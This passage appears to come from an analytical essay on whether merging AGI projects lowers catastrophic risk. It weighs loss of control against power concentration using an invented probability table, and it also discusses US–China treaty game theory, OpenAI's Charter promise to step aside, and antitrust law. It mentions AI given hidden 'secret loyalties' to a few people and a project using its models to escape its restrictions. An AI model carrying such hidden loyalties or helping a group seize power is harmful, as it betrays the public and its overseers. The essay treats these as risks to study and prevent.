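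One reader objected that the value of stealing a model depends on what it can do, so one project should be compared with several at the same level of capability. An attacker would then have the same motive in both cases, but the single project would have better defences. The reply was that the merger itself would convince China that AGI was worth stealing. If so, a merger may protect models better against criminals and weaker states, which stronger defences would deter, than against China.

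### Concentration of power

An AI that obeys its owners could also cause an existential catastrophe if a small group used it to take power permanently. Total risk includes this possibility, so a merger can reduce one source of risk while increasing another.

Davidson and Hadshar think a single project would make a coup more likely for three reasons. It could keep its best systems to itself, because no competitors would force it to sell them. It would work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover that its developers had given an AI "secret loyalties", a hidden bias towards the interests of a few people. But they also note that fierce competition might give a chief executive an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal such loyalties.

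The following table uses invented numbers for illustration. Each project has an independent 3% chance of losing control of its system, and its leaders have a 12% chance of trying to seize power. Each rival project has a 75% chance of stopping such an attempt, which succeeds if no rival stops it.

| Projects | Loss of control | Seizure of power | At least one of the two |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.0% | 12.0% | 14.6% |
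| 2 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 2.2% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 0.7% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 0.2% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 26.3% | under 0.1% | 26.3% |

Three is the safest number of projects here, but that depends on the assumptions. If each project's chance of losing control were above about 6.5%, a single project would be safest. If all the projects shared the same flaw, the risk of losing control would stay at 3% and more projects would always be better. Adding projects lowers the risk of a coup only if rivals are good at stopping one. If each rival had only a 30% chance of doing so, going from one project to two would raise the risk of a coup from 12% to 16%, because twice as many leaders might attempt one.

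This explains much of the disagreement over Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion. They think a single project would probably be worse overall because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure, and they put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. A commenter pointed out that who controls an AI matters only if people do control it, so anyone who thinks an AI takeover is likely should care more about how well the leading project is run than about how many other projects there are. The reply was that even then a merger might do harm by making the race with China worse.

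The table also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. One of the essay's defenders thought it wasn't obvious whether a human dictatorship would be better or worse than rule by an AI, and thought some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

### Separating the dangerous work from the power

Davidson and Hadshar think the choice between merging projects and keeping them separate matters less than the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement. Some designs try to get the benefits of both. A comment on their essay proposes a "Pre-Training Project" that would be the only organisation allowed to pre-train more powerful models. It would also test them for catastrophic risks, but could do almost nothing else. More than five private companies would adapt and sell its models, so that no single company controlled access to AI.

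Conversely, several companies could continue to build models but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. Or the leader could be required to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model, which would limit its lead.

All these designs depend on a government that enforces the rules. The Pre-Training Project would still have the most capable models before anyone else, and could use them to help escape its restrictions. Davidson and Hadshar raise this problem for single projects in general. A company with competitors has to keep selling its services to survive, but a monopoly opens up its models only because a policy requires it to, and it may become powerful enough to ignore the policy.

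### Reducing the number of competing states

Governments can't merge their AGI projects the way companies can, because no higher authority can enforce the agreement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States and China should instead agree that neither will build a superintelligence.

One argument against merging starts from the usual argument for racing, that a superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival would have reason to attack the leading country's data centres before it finished. If the rival could steal the model instead, the race would remain close. A national project that concentrated its work in a few secure places would be an easier target for a single attack. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their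 own country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* likewise warns that an American monopoly, intended to prevent foreign dictatorship, could empower dictators at home.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table reverses the last two figures, but its text makes the intended order clear.) A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q expects 10q from holding back and 1 + q from racing, so it should hold back if q is more than one-ninth. Even very imperfect verification could therefore be enough to make holding back the better choice.

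This result depends on the number of states. If five states decide independently and a single racer ruins the agreement for everyone, a state would need each of the other four to be at least 58% likely to hold back.

The argument depends even more on what a state expects from racing alone. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, so they give lone success a value of only 2. If a government valued it at 12, it would race whatever it expected others to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Even a government concerned only with survival might race. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10%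 would change its decision.

Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other countries could easily observe. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that algorithms will improve until people can eventually build a superintelligence on widely available hardware. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. A treaty between two states may therefore work for only a limited time.

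Other people have proposed a joint project modeled on the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. One of the essay's defenders thought the case for combining the American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging American companies, since the US government can regulate companies but nobody can regulate both countries. But Davidson and Hadshar's side thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree. If spies passed everything they learned to secret national projects, as one participant predicted, the world would have three projects instead of one.

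Rivals can also share safety research without merging their projects. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share a solution to alignment, at least if the solution doesn't also make the rival's systems more powerful.

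### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A company can also choose to leave the race. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would typically do so if the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

It is unclear how much the promise still means. Euronews (2026) pointed out in April that the company's new principles don't mention stepping aside. But OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn the clause, which was still in the Charter on its website in June. In *Our principles*, the April document, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, so it should presumably have announced the end of such an important commitment. The first of the five principles, as OpenAI (2026) restated them in June, is to resist the potential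 of AI to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". The company could cite that principle as a reason not to help a rival become the only AGI project.

Even if the clause still stands, OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. The clause has no effect while OpenAI is ahead, and it doesn't cover the case where two rivals qualify at once. With several companies only a few months apart, either situation is likely. OpenAI's help also might not make the other project safer, because if the remaining companies kept racing, that project might use OpenAI's computing power mostly to go faster.

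The company's investors would have a strong reason to oppose the move. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of the business, and SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The business is a public benefit corporation, so its board has to consider society's interests as well as shareholders'. That would give the board a legal argument for stepping aside, but the board also decides how to weigh those interests.

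Competition law creates another difficulty. OpenAI could stop developing AGI without anyone's permission, but the Charter says it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements" with the other project. Competition authorities exist to prevent agreements of this kind, in which one leading company agrees with another to stop competing.

### Consolidation and competition law

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some cases. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that her combination of fewer competitors and more support is meant to give the remaining firms room for both safety and new capabilities.

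In the invented example with a fixed pool of resources, merging four projects into two lowers the risk from 33% to 28% and lengthens the average wait for AGI from 6.0 to 7.2 years. Doubling the resources of the two remaining projects lowers the risk further, but only to 27%, and cuts the wait to 3.7 years. The merger therefore accounts for most of the reduction in risk, while the extra resources mainly make AGI arrive sooner. People who think the world needs more time to prepare might want the merger without the extra resources.

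Competition law generally works against such mergers, so a government would have to make an exception and probably arrange the merger itself. Companies might welcome this. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's essay expected a single project to charge monopoly prices and to pay researchers less, since they couldn't work elsewhere. The project would then have more money for AGI and might finish earlier. People have reason to distrust companies that ask for exemptions on safety grounds, because companies can profit from having fewer competitors. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported such suspicions after Amodei asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation between companies.

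Companies can get some of the benefits of a merger without merging. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and didn't think it needed an antitrust waiver. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relayed a Bloomberg report, the talks seemed to be about safety work, not a broader agreement to slow down. Two senators had also proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. As described, the exemption would protect companies that warn one another about a danger, but not companies that agree to delay their next model.

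Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that the two companies were negotiating a contract to test each other's models. Each would look for faults the other had missed, and neither would keep the other's data. This would preserve two independent judgements, which a merger might not. But the proposal covers only models already on sale, so the companies would learn little about dangers that arise before release.

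A government that merged its AGI projects would also have to stop new ones from replacing them. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, a second project can cover its costs even after splitting the market. If revenue is $100 billion a year and each project spends $30 billion a year on training, three projects can split the market equally and all make a profit. Merging them into one would leave a monopoly earning $70 billion a year after training costs, and investors would have good reason to fund a competitor unless the government refused to license it.
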